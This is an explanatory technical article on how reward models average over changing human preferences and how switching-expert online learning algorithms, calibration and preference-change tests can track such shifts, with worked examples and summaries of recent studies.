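# Tracking changing human preferences with switching-expert learning algorithms

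## Preference comparisons, reward models and prediction with expert advice

A reward model is trained on human choices to score how much people would like a response. For each choice, a person compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one. AI developers train reward models on thousands of these comparisons, then use the scores to tune language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. The standard method treats people's preferences as fixed. Switching-expert algorithms, which come from the theory of online learning, allow preferences to change. They keep several predictors and shift weight between them as new choices arrive, and researchers have proved limits on how much accuracy this can lose.

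Suppose a user makes 300 comparisons, each between a short answer and a long one. For the first 200, the user wants quick facts and picks the short answer 90% of the time. The user then starts studying for an exam and picks the long answer 90% of the time for the last 100. The short answer has won 190 of the 300 comparisons, so a reward model fitted to all of them gives it a 63% chance of winning the next one. The true chance was 90% before the change and is now 10%, so the model still ranks the short answer first even though the user now prefers the long one.

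### How a reward model averages

The most common kind of reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests. Each response a gets a score r(a), and

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The percentage depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

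*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number, the score r. For each comparison they compute the loss −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the model gave the actual choice a high probability. They then train the model to lower the average loss over the dataset.

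The formula has no place for a date. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out what follows: changes of preference in the data "appear as label noise", that is, as if people had sometimes pressed the wrong button, and old comparisons count as much as fresh ones. The same goes for direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, because it relies on the same formula. (Son and colleagues tested their remedy on simulated changes of preference. Whether real preferences move this way is a separate question.)

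The supposed noise has a precise effect on the fit. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, work out the ideal case, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for every response. At the best fit, a response's average predicted chance of winning equals its average observed rate of winning. With just two responses, this means σ(r(short) − r(long)) = 190/300, so the fitted gap is 0.55, while the user's own gap was +2.2 and then −2.2.

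Halpern and colleagues consider people who disagree with each other, but the same arithmetic applies when one person's preferences change over time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) covers both cases. It proves that reward learning averages over any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the choice but is missing from the model's input, and that the resulting ranking matches a Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. The date of a comparison is hidden context if the model never receives it.

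Borda counts favour compromises, which can make the ranking badly wrong here. Suppose there is also a medium-length answer. Early on, the user picks short over medium 60% of the time and medium over long 90% of the time. Later, the figures are the same but with short and long swapped. With equal amounts of data from both periods, medium beats each of the others 65% of the time and ranks first, although it was never the user's favourite.

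### From scores to behaviour

The reward model is only a means. In the last step developers sample responses from the language model, score them, and change the language model so that it produces high-scoring ones more often. The usual objective is to maximise

average r(response) − β · KL(tuned model ‖ starting model).

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the tuned model's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. In the distribution that exactly maximises the objective, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

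Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in the scores can become large ones here. With the earlier gap of 0.55 and β set at 0.1, the short answer's odds against the long one rise by a factor of e^5.5, roughly 240. A language model that initially wrote short and long answers equally often would now write short ones more than 99% of the time, for a user who currently wants long ones nine times in ten.

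### Prediction with expert advice

Throwing away old data would help this user, but only if someone knew when to do it. Prediction with expert advice approaches the problem differently. It assumes a pool of k predictors, called experts, and asks how well an algorithm can do by combining them. An expert can be anything that issues predictions; here it is usually a reward model that gives the probability of each possible choice. The algorithm that weights the experts is the tracker. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, set out the protocol, which for comparisons runs as follows:

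1. Each expert gives a probability for each of the two possible picks.
2. The tracker mixes these into one probability of its own.
3. The person picks, and the label arrives.
4. The tracker and every expert incur a loss that depends on the probability they gave to that pick, and the tracker updates its weights for the next round.

The tracker makes each prediction before the label is known, so its total loss measures how well it forecasts, and no separate test set is needed.

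The loss is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in nats. A predictor that gave the actual pick a probability of 90% loses 0.105 nats, one that gave it 50% loses 0.693, one that gave it 10% loses 2.303, and one that gave it zero loses an infinite amount. Developers minimise the same quantity when they train a reward model, since σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) is the probability the model gave to the actual pick. Reward models can therefore be added to the pool of experts without modification.

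Nothing in the protocol says where the labels come from. They may follow a fixed pattern, drift, jump, or come from an opponent who is trying to make the tracker look bad. With no assumptions of that kind, no algorithm can promise a small total loss, because the picks may simply be unpredictable. What it can promise is a small loss relative to some standard. That difference is the regret. In the foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), the computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes regret as the online counterpart of estimation error in statistics, with more freedom in choosing the comparator. The oldest choice gives static regret:

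static regret = total loss of the tracker − total loss of the single best expert in hindsight.

### The Bayesian mixture and its bound

A very simple tracker does almost perfectly by this standard. It starts with weight 1/k on every expert and predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities. After each pick, it multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the pick, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This update is Bayes' rule with the experts as hypotheses. Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997) note in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* that people have rediscovered this method many times in data compression, statistics and investment.

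The proof of its guarantee takes three steps. Write P_i for the product of all the probabilities that expert i gave to the actual picks, so that the expert's total log loss is −ln P_i. Because of the rescaling, the tracker's own probabilities multiply out to the plain average of these products:

Q = (1/k)(P_1 + P_2 + … + P_k).

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so Q ≥ P_best/k. Take minus the logarithm of both sides:

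total loss of the tracker ≤ total loss of the best expert + ln k.

So the static regret is at most ln k, which is 0.7 nats for two experts, 6.9 for a thousand and 13.8 for a million. This bound does not grow with the number of comparisons, and it holds for every possible sequence of picks. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) observe in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* that no other tracker can improve on it in the worst case. In the first round, some expert must have a weight of 1/k or less. If that expert is right and all the others gave the pick zero probability, the tracker loses at least ln k in that round.

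The guarantee is relative to the reward models in the pool, so if all of them are poor, the mixture is about as poor as the best one.

### Why the best single expert is the wrong target

The same formula also implies that the mixture never does better than the best single expert, because an average is never larger than its largest term, so Q ≤ P_best. Koolen and de Rooij give this as their reason for considering trackers that switch between experts. Different experts may be best in different periods, they argue, so a tracker that could switch might beat every one of them by a wide margin.

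The user with the exam shows how wide. Give the tracker two experts, one that always puts 90% on the short answer and one that always puts 90% on the long answer. Their losses in nats, rounded, come to:

| Predictor | First 200 comparisons | Last 100 comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" expert | 65.0 | 208.3 | 273.3 |
| "Long" expert | 416.6 | 32.5 | 449.1 |
| Bayesian mixture of the two | 65.7 | 208.3 | 274.0 |
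| Constant 63% on short | 102.3 | 94.9 | 197.1 |
| "Short" expert, then "long" expert | 65.0 | 32.5 | 97.5 |

The mixture's static regret is 0.7 nats, as guaranteed, but its predictions for the last 100 comparisons are useless because the "short" expert still has almost all the weight. Each short pick multiplies the odds in favour of that expert by nine, and each long pick divides them by nine. The first 200 comparisons contain 180 short picks and 20 long ones, which brings the odds to 9^160 to one. Under the new preference, the odds shrink by a factor of 9^8 every ten comparisons, so the two experts are level again only after another 200. The mixture therefore takes as long to drop the old preference as that preference lasted.

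Adding experts to the pool does not fix this. A third expert that always gives 63% would become the best single expert, and the guarantee would then put the mixture within ln 3, or 1.1 nats, of it. But that expert is the averaged reward model this section began with, which is still about 100 nats worse than switching once at the right moment.

Hu (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*, describes the same failure in general terms: once an expert's weight has become very small, multiplicative updates can restore it only gradually, so the tracker keeps following a regime that has ended. The problem also arises outside preference tracking. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, compared forecasts of British inflation. Before 2020, a model that used only past inflation beat a model built on individual shop prices at every forecasting horizon; after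 2020, the shop-price model won at nearly every horizon. They then used a switching-expert algorithm to combine these two forecasts with a third based on macroeconomic data. The combination did about as well as the past-inflation model before 2020 and better than it at all 24 monthly horizons afterwards. The study covers one country and essentially one big shock, so it is thin evidence for how often switching helps, but it does show a case in which no single expert was the right standard.

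### Switching regret

The remedy is to change what the tracker is up against. Cut the sequence of comparisons into m segments, stretches of time in which one expert is the best choice. Pick the best expert for each segment, and choose the cuts as well as hindsight allows. Then

switching regret = total loss of the tracker − total loss of the best sequence of experts with m segments.

With m = 1, this is static regret again. With m = 2, the standard in the example is the last row of the table, and the Bayesian mixture's regret rises from 0.7 to 176.5 nats. In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) proved bounds on this kind of regret by generalising earlier results about the single best expert.

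The ln k bound can be applied even to a competitor that switches experts exactly when the user's preference changes, because a sequence of experts is itself an expert. For example, following the first reward model up to comparison 200 and then the second gives a probability in every round. With two experts and 300 comparisons, there are 299 places to switch and two possible orders, so 598 sequences switch exactly once. A Bayesian mixture over all 598 has a regret of at most ln 598, or 6.4 nats, against the best of them. For the user with the exam, its total loss is therefore at most 104 nats, compared with 274 for the ordinary mixture.

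With ten experts, 10,000 comparisons and ten segments, there are about 10^40 sequences, far too many to store a weight for each. The bound is still modest, at 92 nats, or less than a hundredth of a nat per comparison. Practical algorithms get close to this guarantee with far fewer weights, and they fall into three families. Fixed share, Herbster and Warmuth's own algorithm, keeps one weight per expert and after every update redistributes a small fraction of the total across the pool, so that any expert can regain weight. Hidden-Markov methods treat the identity of the current best expert as an unseen state that changes with set probabilities. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) uses them to describe many older algorithms in a common framework. Sleeping experts, which Freund and colleagues call specialists, may abstain in some rounds, and the tracker then leaves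 their weights unchanged. The families overlap a good deal. For example, Adamskiy and colleagues prove that one natural way of building a tracker from sleeping experts produces fixed share with a switching rate that varies over time.

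## Checking whether preferences have changed, and in what way

A switching algorithm moves weight whenever recent picks fit a different expert better, whatever the reason. If nothing has changed, allowing for one switch does little harm. In the 300-comparison example, it raises the bound from 0.7 nats to 6.4. Misreading the cause of a change can do far more harm. If a developer hires new annotators halfway through, the tracker may drop a reward model that still describes the original annotators well, and the mistake won't show up in the tracker's total loss.

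Inconsistent labelling, a different mix of people, different prompts, and preferences that depend on the situation are often mistaken for a change in preferences. A developer can test for each.

### Inconsistent labelling

People with fixed preferences still contradict themselves. Before the exam, the user in the example picks the short answer 90% of the time. If that user sees the same pair twice, the two picks agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The other 18% of the time, the picks differ, which looks like a change of mind even though the user's preferences haven't changed.

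Measured agreement is often lower than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is at least ten points either way. Even if the 68% is exact, it doesn't show that preferences changed, because someone with a fixed 80% chance of picking one response over the other would make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

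To detect change, a developer needs a baseline: the same items shown twice on one date and again on a later date. Let p be the chance of picking the short answer on the early date and q the chance on the late one. Two picks from different dates disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two picks from the same date disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtract the average of the same-date figures and what remains is

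disagreement between dates − average disagreement within a date = (p − q)².

For the user with the exam, this is 82% − 18% = 64%, which a handful of repeats would reveal. If the preference only weakens from 90% to 70%, the difference is 34% − 30% = 4%, and separating the two figures by two standard errors takes roughly 1,100 repeats of each kind. Repeated items are therefore much better for detecting reversals than mild shifts. The formula also assumes that people don't remember their earlier pick. If they do, their answers within a session are too consistent, and the gap between dates can be mistaken for a change in preference.

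Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used this kind of design. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, 60 times per session, and analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models agreed. Constant labelling noise would lower agreement equally at every gap, so this is evidence of some real change within two weeks. A tracker shouldn't necessarily adapt to all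 of this change, because some participants had started using fewer of the patients' features, which could reflect either careful thought or boredom.

Some items are useless for this test because nobody has a preference about them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. One annotator had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers collected 44 cases in which someone had given an identical prompt and response scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as involving no underlying preference, 14 as judgments made up on the spot, four as mistakes, and one as a real but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the counts don't measure how common inconsistency is. The results still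 suggest repeating items that people plausibly care about. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend rewording some items and swapping the order of others, to catch answers that depend on phrasing or position.

Some of the inconsistency in repeated preference judgments may come from the preference question itself. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that annotators were highly consistent when they rated how similar two responses were, then rated the same pair again after a long delay with the order reversed.

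Asking annotators to confirm their choices can't replace repeating items. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 50 people compared AI responses and, on some trials, were secretly shown the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They didn't notice in 91% of 200 such trials, and many justified a choice they had never made. The same participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of comparisons, only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

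Repetition could also change the answers by itself, as people get used to the task. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a check for this in which 24 people rated the same seven ideas in two waves. The average rating rose by 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval (−0.24 to 0.51) does not rule out a modest effect.

### Different people and different prompts

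Suppose 60% of labels come from people who pick the short answer nine times in ten, and 40% from people who pick the long one equally often. The short answer wins 58% of comparisons. If the shares swap, it wins 42%, even though no one's preferences have changed.

Reweighting separates the two effects. Let w be each group's share of the labels and r its rate of picking the short answer, with a prime for the later period:

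change in the overall rate = Σ w(r′ − r) + Σ (w′ − w)r′.

The part containing r′ − r measures change within groups, and the part containing w′ − w measures change in the mix of groups. In the example, the within-group part is zero, so the change in mix accounts for all 16 points.

Annotators disagree often enough that a change of annotators could look like a change in preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared the verdicts of trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public on the same 209 pairs, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so most of the changes a developer saw after switching groups would be between a tie and a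 preference. Developers can't count on such differences averaging out, because disagreement came largely from stable tendencies of particular annotators in the labelling data analysed in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026).

Reweighting corrects only for the groups a developer has recorded. A fixed panel avoids that limitation by following the same people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *PRISM-X* that this is feasible, having brought back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants after two years. The right comparison is between these 530 people's new and earlier answers, because the people who return may differ from those who don't.

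However, a panel doesn't hold the prompts constant. PRISM participants wrote their own, and they saw responses from different models in the two rounds. If people ask harder questions in the second round, longer answers may win more often for that reason alone. The same reweighting formula can adjust for this, with types of prompt in place of groups of people. A cleaner remedy is to include the same small set of old prompts and responses in every round.

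### Preferences that depend on the situation

The user with the exam may want long answers about coursework and still want short answers about everything else. In that case the user is asking about coursework more often, but their preferences haven't changed. A tracker that switches to the "long" expert will choose the wrong length for other questions.

To check whether a preference has changed, the developer can test it again in the old situation, for example by showing the user a pair of answers about train times during exam season. If the user chooses the short answer as often as before, the developer should give the reward model the missing context. If the user now usually rejects it there too, the preference itself has changed. People seem able to make this distinction reliably. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should apply what it remembers about a user, two annotators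 read 400 situations and judged separately whether a preference was still valid and whether it applied there. They agreed on every case for validity and on 99.25% for applicability, though the situations were written to make the difference clear.

A preference change that passes all these tests is real, but the system may have caused it. For example, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human afterwards.

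### How often life events change preferences

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. In each survey, they used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences on matters such as food, daily routine, work style and risk. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, named six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six preferences again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

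The main result covers 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings. After 17.5% of them (95% confidence interval 13.2–21.9%), two to five of the six related preferences had moved by at least three points. Those ratings moved by 3.64 points on average. The result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Minimum movement | Share of events after which two to five of six ratings moved that far |
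|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Participants chose both the events and the preferences, so the study measures change where people already expected it. A randomly chosen preference would presumably change less over a randomly chosen fortnight. The sample is also narrow, since nearly all participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Participants rated their everyday tastes and did not compare chatbot responses.

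Rating noise is the most serious worry. If noise alone moved each rating by three points or more 13% of the time, independently of the others, about 17.5% of events would pass the test without any real change in preferences. But those events would average 2.2 shifted ratings each, and the actual average was 2.6, so shifts cluster more than independent noise predicts. Real effects of events would produce such clustering, but so would a few careless participants.

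Li and colleagues left cancelled and postponed events out of their estimate but recorded which ones they were, so the dataset allows a better check. Applying the same threshold to the cancelled events would show how often ratings move this much when the planned experience never takes place. Until someone makes that comparison, 17.5% is best read as the rate of large reported shifts around self-chosen events, and some of those shifts may be noise.

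### Changes that language models miss

Li and colleagues used the human data to build a benchmark of 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has six months of conversation with an assistant. When a preference changes, the user mentions the life event behind it without stating the new preference in that conversation. The model must then choose which of five responses suits the user now. One of the wrong responses fits the outdated preference.

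The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores could fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five other model runs had answered wrongly without the history. When models erred on a changed preference, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. All 25 models exceeded 25%, but almost all of the excess comes from questions generated with OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%. On questions generated with the two other models, it was 25.7% and 24.6%.

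Stronger evidence comes from a smaller experiment on 200 questions. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 27.0% and 58.0% when they received only the relevant conversations, no better than with the full history. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change outright, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words. They had trouble inferring the change, even when given only the conversations that showed it.

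None of this tests a switching algorithm, which takes users' choices as input rather than conversations, but it does show the value of asking. When a user mentions a new job or a diagnosis, a system can gather evidence that the conversation lacks by asking about their preferences directly or having them compare a few options on topics the change might affect.

### What user histories show

Real histories offer weaker evidence of change, but over much longer periods. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, a system that updates a personalised language model as new text arrives, examined Amazon reviews and the abstracts of scientific papers. They gave an unpersonalised model one batch of a user's earlier writing and measured its average log loss on what the user wrote next:

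| Text given to the model | Amazon reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| User's most recent batch | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| A random earlier batch from the same user | 2.474 | 2.041 |
| User's oldest batch | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| Another user's batch | 2.539 | 2.058 |
| Nothing | 2.523 | 2.046 |

The most recent text predicts best in both datasets, but it beats a random earlier batch by only a small margin, 0.02 for reviews and 0.05 for abstracts. For reviews, a random earlier batch brings about two thirds of the benefit of the latest one, so most of the gain comes from knowing anything about the user at all. For abstracts, it brings only about a tenth, and using the oldest batch is slightly worse than using none.

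Xie and colleagues also found that two texts by the same user become less similar as the time between them grows. They take these results as evidence of shifting preferences. But researchers move to new topics and shoppers review new products, so much of the drop in similarity could be the prompt problem again. Separating the two would require comparing old and new texts on the same topic.

### Four kinds of change

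Once a developer is confident that preferences have changed, the shape of the change decides what the tracker needs.

In a **sudden change**, as with the user who has an exam, one expert is right for a while and then another is. Switching regret suits this case well because a few long segments describe it. The tracker needs to keep enough weight on the unused expert for that expert to recover quickly, and it needs a low switching rate because most comparisons involve no switch.

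**Gradual change** doesn't divide into periods of stable preference. Suppose a user's preference slides from 90% short to 90% long over several months. Halfway through, the right prediction is 50% short. A tracker with only the "short" and "long" experts can predict this by weighting them equally, but a single pick shifts the odds between them ninefold, so the balance doesn't last. The pool needs experts that predict intermediate probabilities, or experts that keep learning. Averages over many people don't reliably show whether change is gradual. If everyone switches abruptly but on different dates, the average still declines smoothly, and the falling agreement in Keswani and colleagues' study could come from such abrupt switches. Telling the two apart requires measuring the same person several times.

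**Partial change** affects some preferences but not others. In the HorizonBench study, qualifying events changed an average of 2.6 of the six related ratings, although the definition excludes events that changed all six. If each expert is a complete reward model, switching experts because a user's taste in food has changed may also discard what the old expert had learned about the user's preferences at work. The tracker then needs separate weights for separate topics, and the developer needs separate scores for changed and unchanged preferences. Xie and colleagues tested simulated film fans who reversed their opinion of some genres and did not mention others. A version of their system with a fixed picture of the user had an overall accuracy of 66.8%, but it was right about 99.3% of the unmentioned genres and only 1.0% of the reversed ones.

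**Returning change** is a shift back to an earlier preference, as when a user wants short answers again after an exam. A tracker that kept its "short" expert only has to restore that expert's weight, while one that deleted it must train a replacement from new comparisons. Detecting a return takes at least three rounds of repeated items, because surveys only before and after the exam would find no change. If the returns follow something the developer can record, such as the university calendar, adding that to the reward model's input may remove the need to switch experts.

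## Choosing the experts and scoring their predictions

A tracker can only shift weight between the experts in its pool, so the pool limits which preference changes it can follow. Before running any update, a developer has to choose which reward models to include as experts and convert each model's scores into comparable probabilities.

### From scores to log loss

For responses a and b, reward model i predicts

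p_i(a preferred to b) = σ((r_i(a) − r_i(b)) / T_i).

It then incurs log loss on the person's pick. The developer chooses the temperature T_i, which must be positive, and T_i = 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

A single score is not a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The scale of the scores matters, because multiplying every score by a constant keeps the ranking of responses but changes every probability. This can ruin an expert. Suppose a user picks the short answer 90% of the time:

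| Score gap in favour of short | Probability given to short | Loss on a short pick | Loss on a long pick | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 6.6 (three times as large) | 99.86% | 0.001 | 6.593 | 0.661 |
| 8.8 (four times as large) | 99.98% | 0.000 | 8.789 | 0.879 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.441 |
| 0 (coin flip) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The first four experts all rank the answers correctly, but tripling the scores makes an expert barely better than a coin flip, and quadrupling them makes it worse than one. A single long pick cuts the tripled expert's weight by a factor of 73 relative to the first expert's. The tripled expert then needs about 41 short picks in a row to catch up, but this user picks the long answer once in every ten comparisons. After 100 comparisons, even the less confident 70% expert would have about three billion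 times the tripled expert's weight.

### Calibrating each expert

An expert is calibrated if the responses it gives an 80% chance of winning do win 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual correction for a miscalibrated expert is temperature scaling, which divides its logits by the constant T that minimises average log loss on held-out comparisons. For the expert whose logits were tripled, T = 3 restores the 90%.

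Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tested this on two language models acting as judges. They grouped predictions by size and averaged the difference between predicted and actual rates. Temperature scaling cut this calibration error from 0.129 to 0.083 for one model and from 0.210 to 0.153 for the other, and agreement with the majority label hardly changed. Their labels came from a third language model playing various personas, so the figures don't show how badly calibrated reward models are on real people. *RewardUQ* (2026) measured reward models directly on a public benchmark and found calibration errors below 0.1, though an average can hide a few very confident mistakes.

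Each expert needs its own temperature. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025), the best temperature differed even between qualities that the same model judged. Calibration data should come from the period or the people that the expert is meant to represent. If a developer calibrated the "long" expert on comparisons from before the exam, when its favourite lost 90% of the time, the best temperature would be infinite, and the expert would always predict 50%, making it useless once the exam came.

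Reward models can also be underconfident. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement between annotators only by shrinking the gap between scores. A model fitted to a divided group may therefore give a 60% probability to a choice that one member would make 90% of the time. Dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 widens the gap again.

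Where calibration data are scarce, a developer can include each reward model at three temperatures and let the tracker weight the versions by how well they predict. This triples the pool, which adds ln 3, or 1.1 nats, to the static regret bound and at least as much again for every switch. It also helps to set a minimum probability of, say, 0.1% for every possible pick. This limits an expert's loss on any one pick to 6.9 nats and adds only about 0.001 nats when the expert is right.

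### Mixing probabilities instead of scores

Converting each expert's scores into probabilities before averaging prevents an expert from dominating just because its scores are larger. Suppose expert A has a gap of 2.2 in favour of the short answer, and expert B, whose scores run ten times larger, has a gap of 22 in favour of the long one. With 90% of the weight on A, the average gap is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 22 = −0.2, which favours the long answer despite A's larger weight. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the short answer 81%. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes the same problem in training image generators, where the reward that varies most dominates a weighted sum.

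Putting the scores on a common scale helps, but the proof of the ln k bound relies on averaging probabilities. The averaged probability of the pick is at least w times the probability that an expert with weight w gave it, however wrong the other experts are. Averaging scores doesn't guarantee this: with equal weights on A and B, the loss on a short pick would be 9.9 nats with averaged scores and 0.8 nats with averaged probabilities.

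Tuning a language model requires a score for each response, but the mixture only gives probabilities for pairs. A developer can choose a reference response for each prompt and score any other response by the log of the mixture's probability that it is preferred to the reference. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) computes a similar log-probability for each reward model separately and adds them up, which favors responses that are good in every respect. A tracker should average the experts' probabilities before taking the log, because its weights represent uncertainty about which expert is right. The ranking of responses can depend on the reference, so it is worth trying more than one.

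### What to put in the pool

The simplest pool is a series of dated snapshots, made by training a reward model on each month's comparisons and freezing it. This pool works well when old preferences return, because the earlier models are still in it. New preferences aren't represented until the next snapshot. Snapshots also reflect any change in annotators or prompts, so the tests from the previous section should come first.

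A longer series of monthly models adds little regret (ln 24, or 3.2 nats, for two years of models) but needs much more storage. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 24 copies take nearly 400 gigabytes. Developers can avoid most of this by sharing one frozen language model and training a small output layer, or head, for each month. *RewardUQ* found that these heads work much better when the shared model has already been trained as a reward model.

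A second option is one head per attribute, such as brevity, caution or warmth. These heads can track a change in one attribute alone, as when a user starts wanting longer answers but not colder ones. But changes in any attribute left out go undetected, and someone usually has to label responses for each attribute. A mixture of a brevity expert and a warmth expert also treats only one of them as the explanation for the user's choices, so it can understate the preferences of a user who cares about both. If both experts give 90% to a short, warm answer over a long, cold one, the mixture gives 90% too, but such a user might choose it 99% of the time.

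The remedy is to make each expert a whole combination of attribute preferences. With three attributes, each of which the user may want, avoid or ignore, there are 27 combinations and the static bound is only 3.3 nats. Each expert adds up its attribute scores, so the scores need a common scale. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) standardises each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *PREFER* (2026), a system for personalised review summaries, updates a user's attribute weights directly instead of using combinations. Its regret bound allows for changing preferences, but the paper notes that the bound does not establish how close the learned weights are to the user's own.

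Models for user groups suit someone who moves from one known type to another, such as a beginner who becomes a specialist. However, every group needs enough labels, and group membership may predict an individual's preferences poorly. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), demographic and ideological traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. The paper instead fits a set of reward models without predefined groups, so that the share of models that score a response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

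Finally, the experts can be written hypotheses about a user, such as "prefers practical steps to general advice". A language model predicts the user's choice under each one. This pool is the easiest to extend, because adding an expert only requires writing a sentence, and it can track any preference that a sentence can describe. However, it requires a language-model call for every hypothesis at every comparison, and the model's probabilities have not been calibrated.

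### MiCRo: heads learned from ordinary comparisons

Attribute heads don't have to start from attribute labels. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, learn them from plain comparisons. Their motivation is a theorem. Suppose the labels come from K groups, each supplying at least a share ρ. Then a single Bradley-Terry model must lose at least

2ρK × (variance of the choice probabilities between groups)

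more per comparison than a predictor that receives the group behind each label. With two equal groups that pick the short answer 90% and 10% of the time, the bound is 0.32 nats and the true difference is 0.37. But a fixed, equal mixture of two perfect group models would also predict 50% here and lose just as much. Having several reward models only pays if something moves the weights.

In MiCRo, that is a router, a small network that reads the prompt and gives each head a weight. The heads sit on a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. Training lowers

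−ln Σ_k w_k(prompt) · σ(r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected)),

plus a term that discourages the router from relying on a single head. This is a mixture of probabilities, and the heads specialise by themselves. On RPR, a dataset in which each comparison has a stated criterion, one of the ten heads got 100% of the clarity comparisons right and 33% of the creativity ones. Another got 28% and 90%.

In the second stage, the router also receives a description of what the user wants and 50 labelled comparisons per criterion. For each comparison, a head's target weight is its old weight times e^(−loss/τ), rescaled so the weights sum to 1, and the router learns to produce these targets. With τ = 1, this is the Bayesian update. Shen and colleagues set τ at 0.001 or lower, so if one head's loss is 0.01 nats lower than another's, its weight relative to the other grows by a factor of at least 22,000. Almost all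 the target weight then goes to the head with the lowest loss on that one comparison, and the ln k guarantee no longer applies.

The router averaged 82.2% accuracy on RPR, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model and 78.4% for a mixture with fixed weights. Picking the best head for each criterion in hindsight would have given 92.1%, so the router missed much of the possible gain. The gain was much smaller, 81.1% against 80.0%, when the heads came from a large general dataset. Using too few heads lowered accuracy. Adding extra heads did little harm to the heads themselves, but the router then needed more labelled examples.

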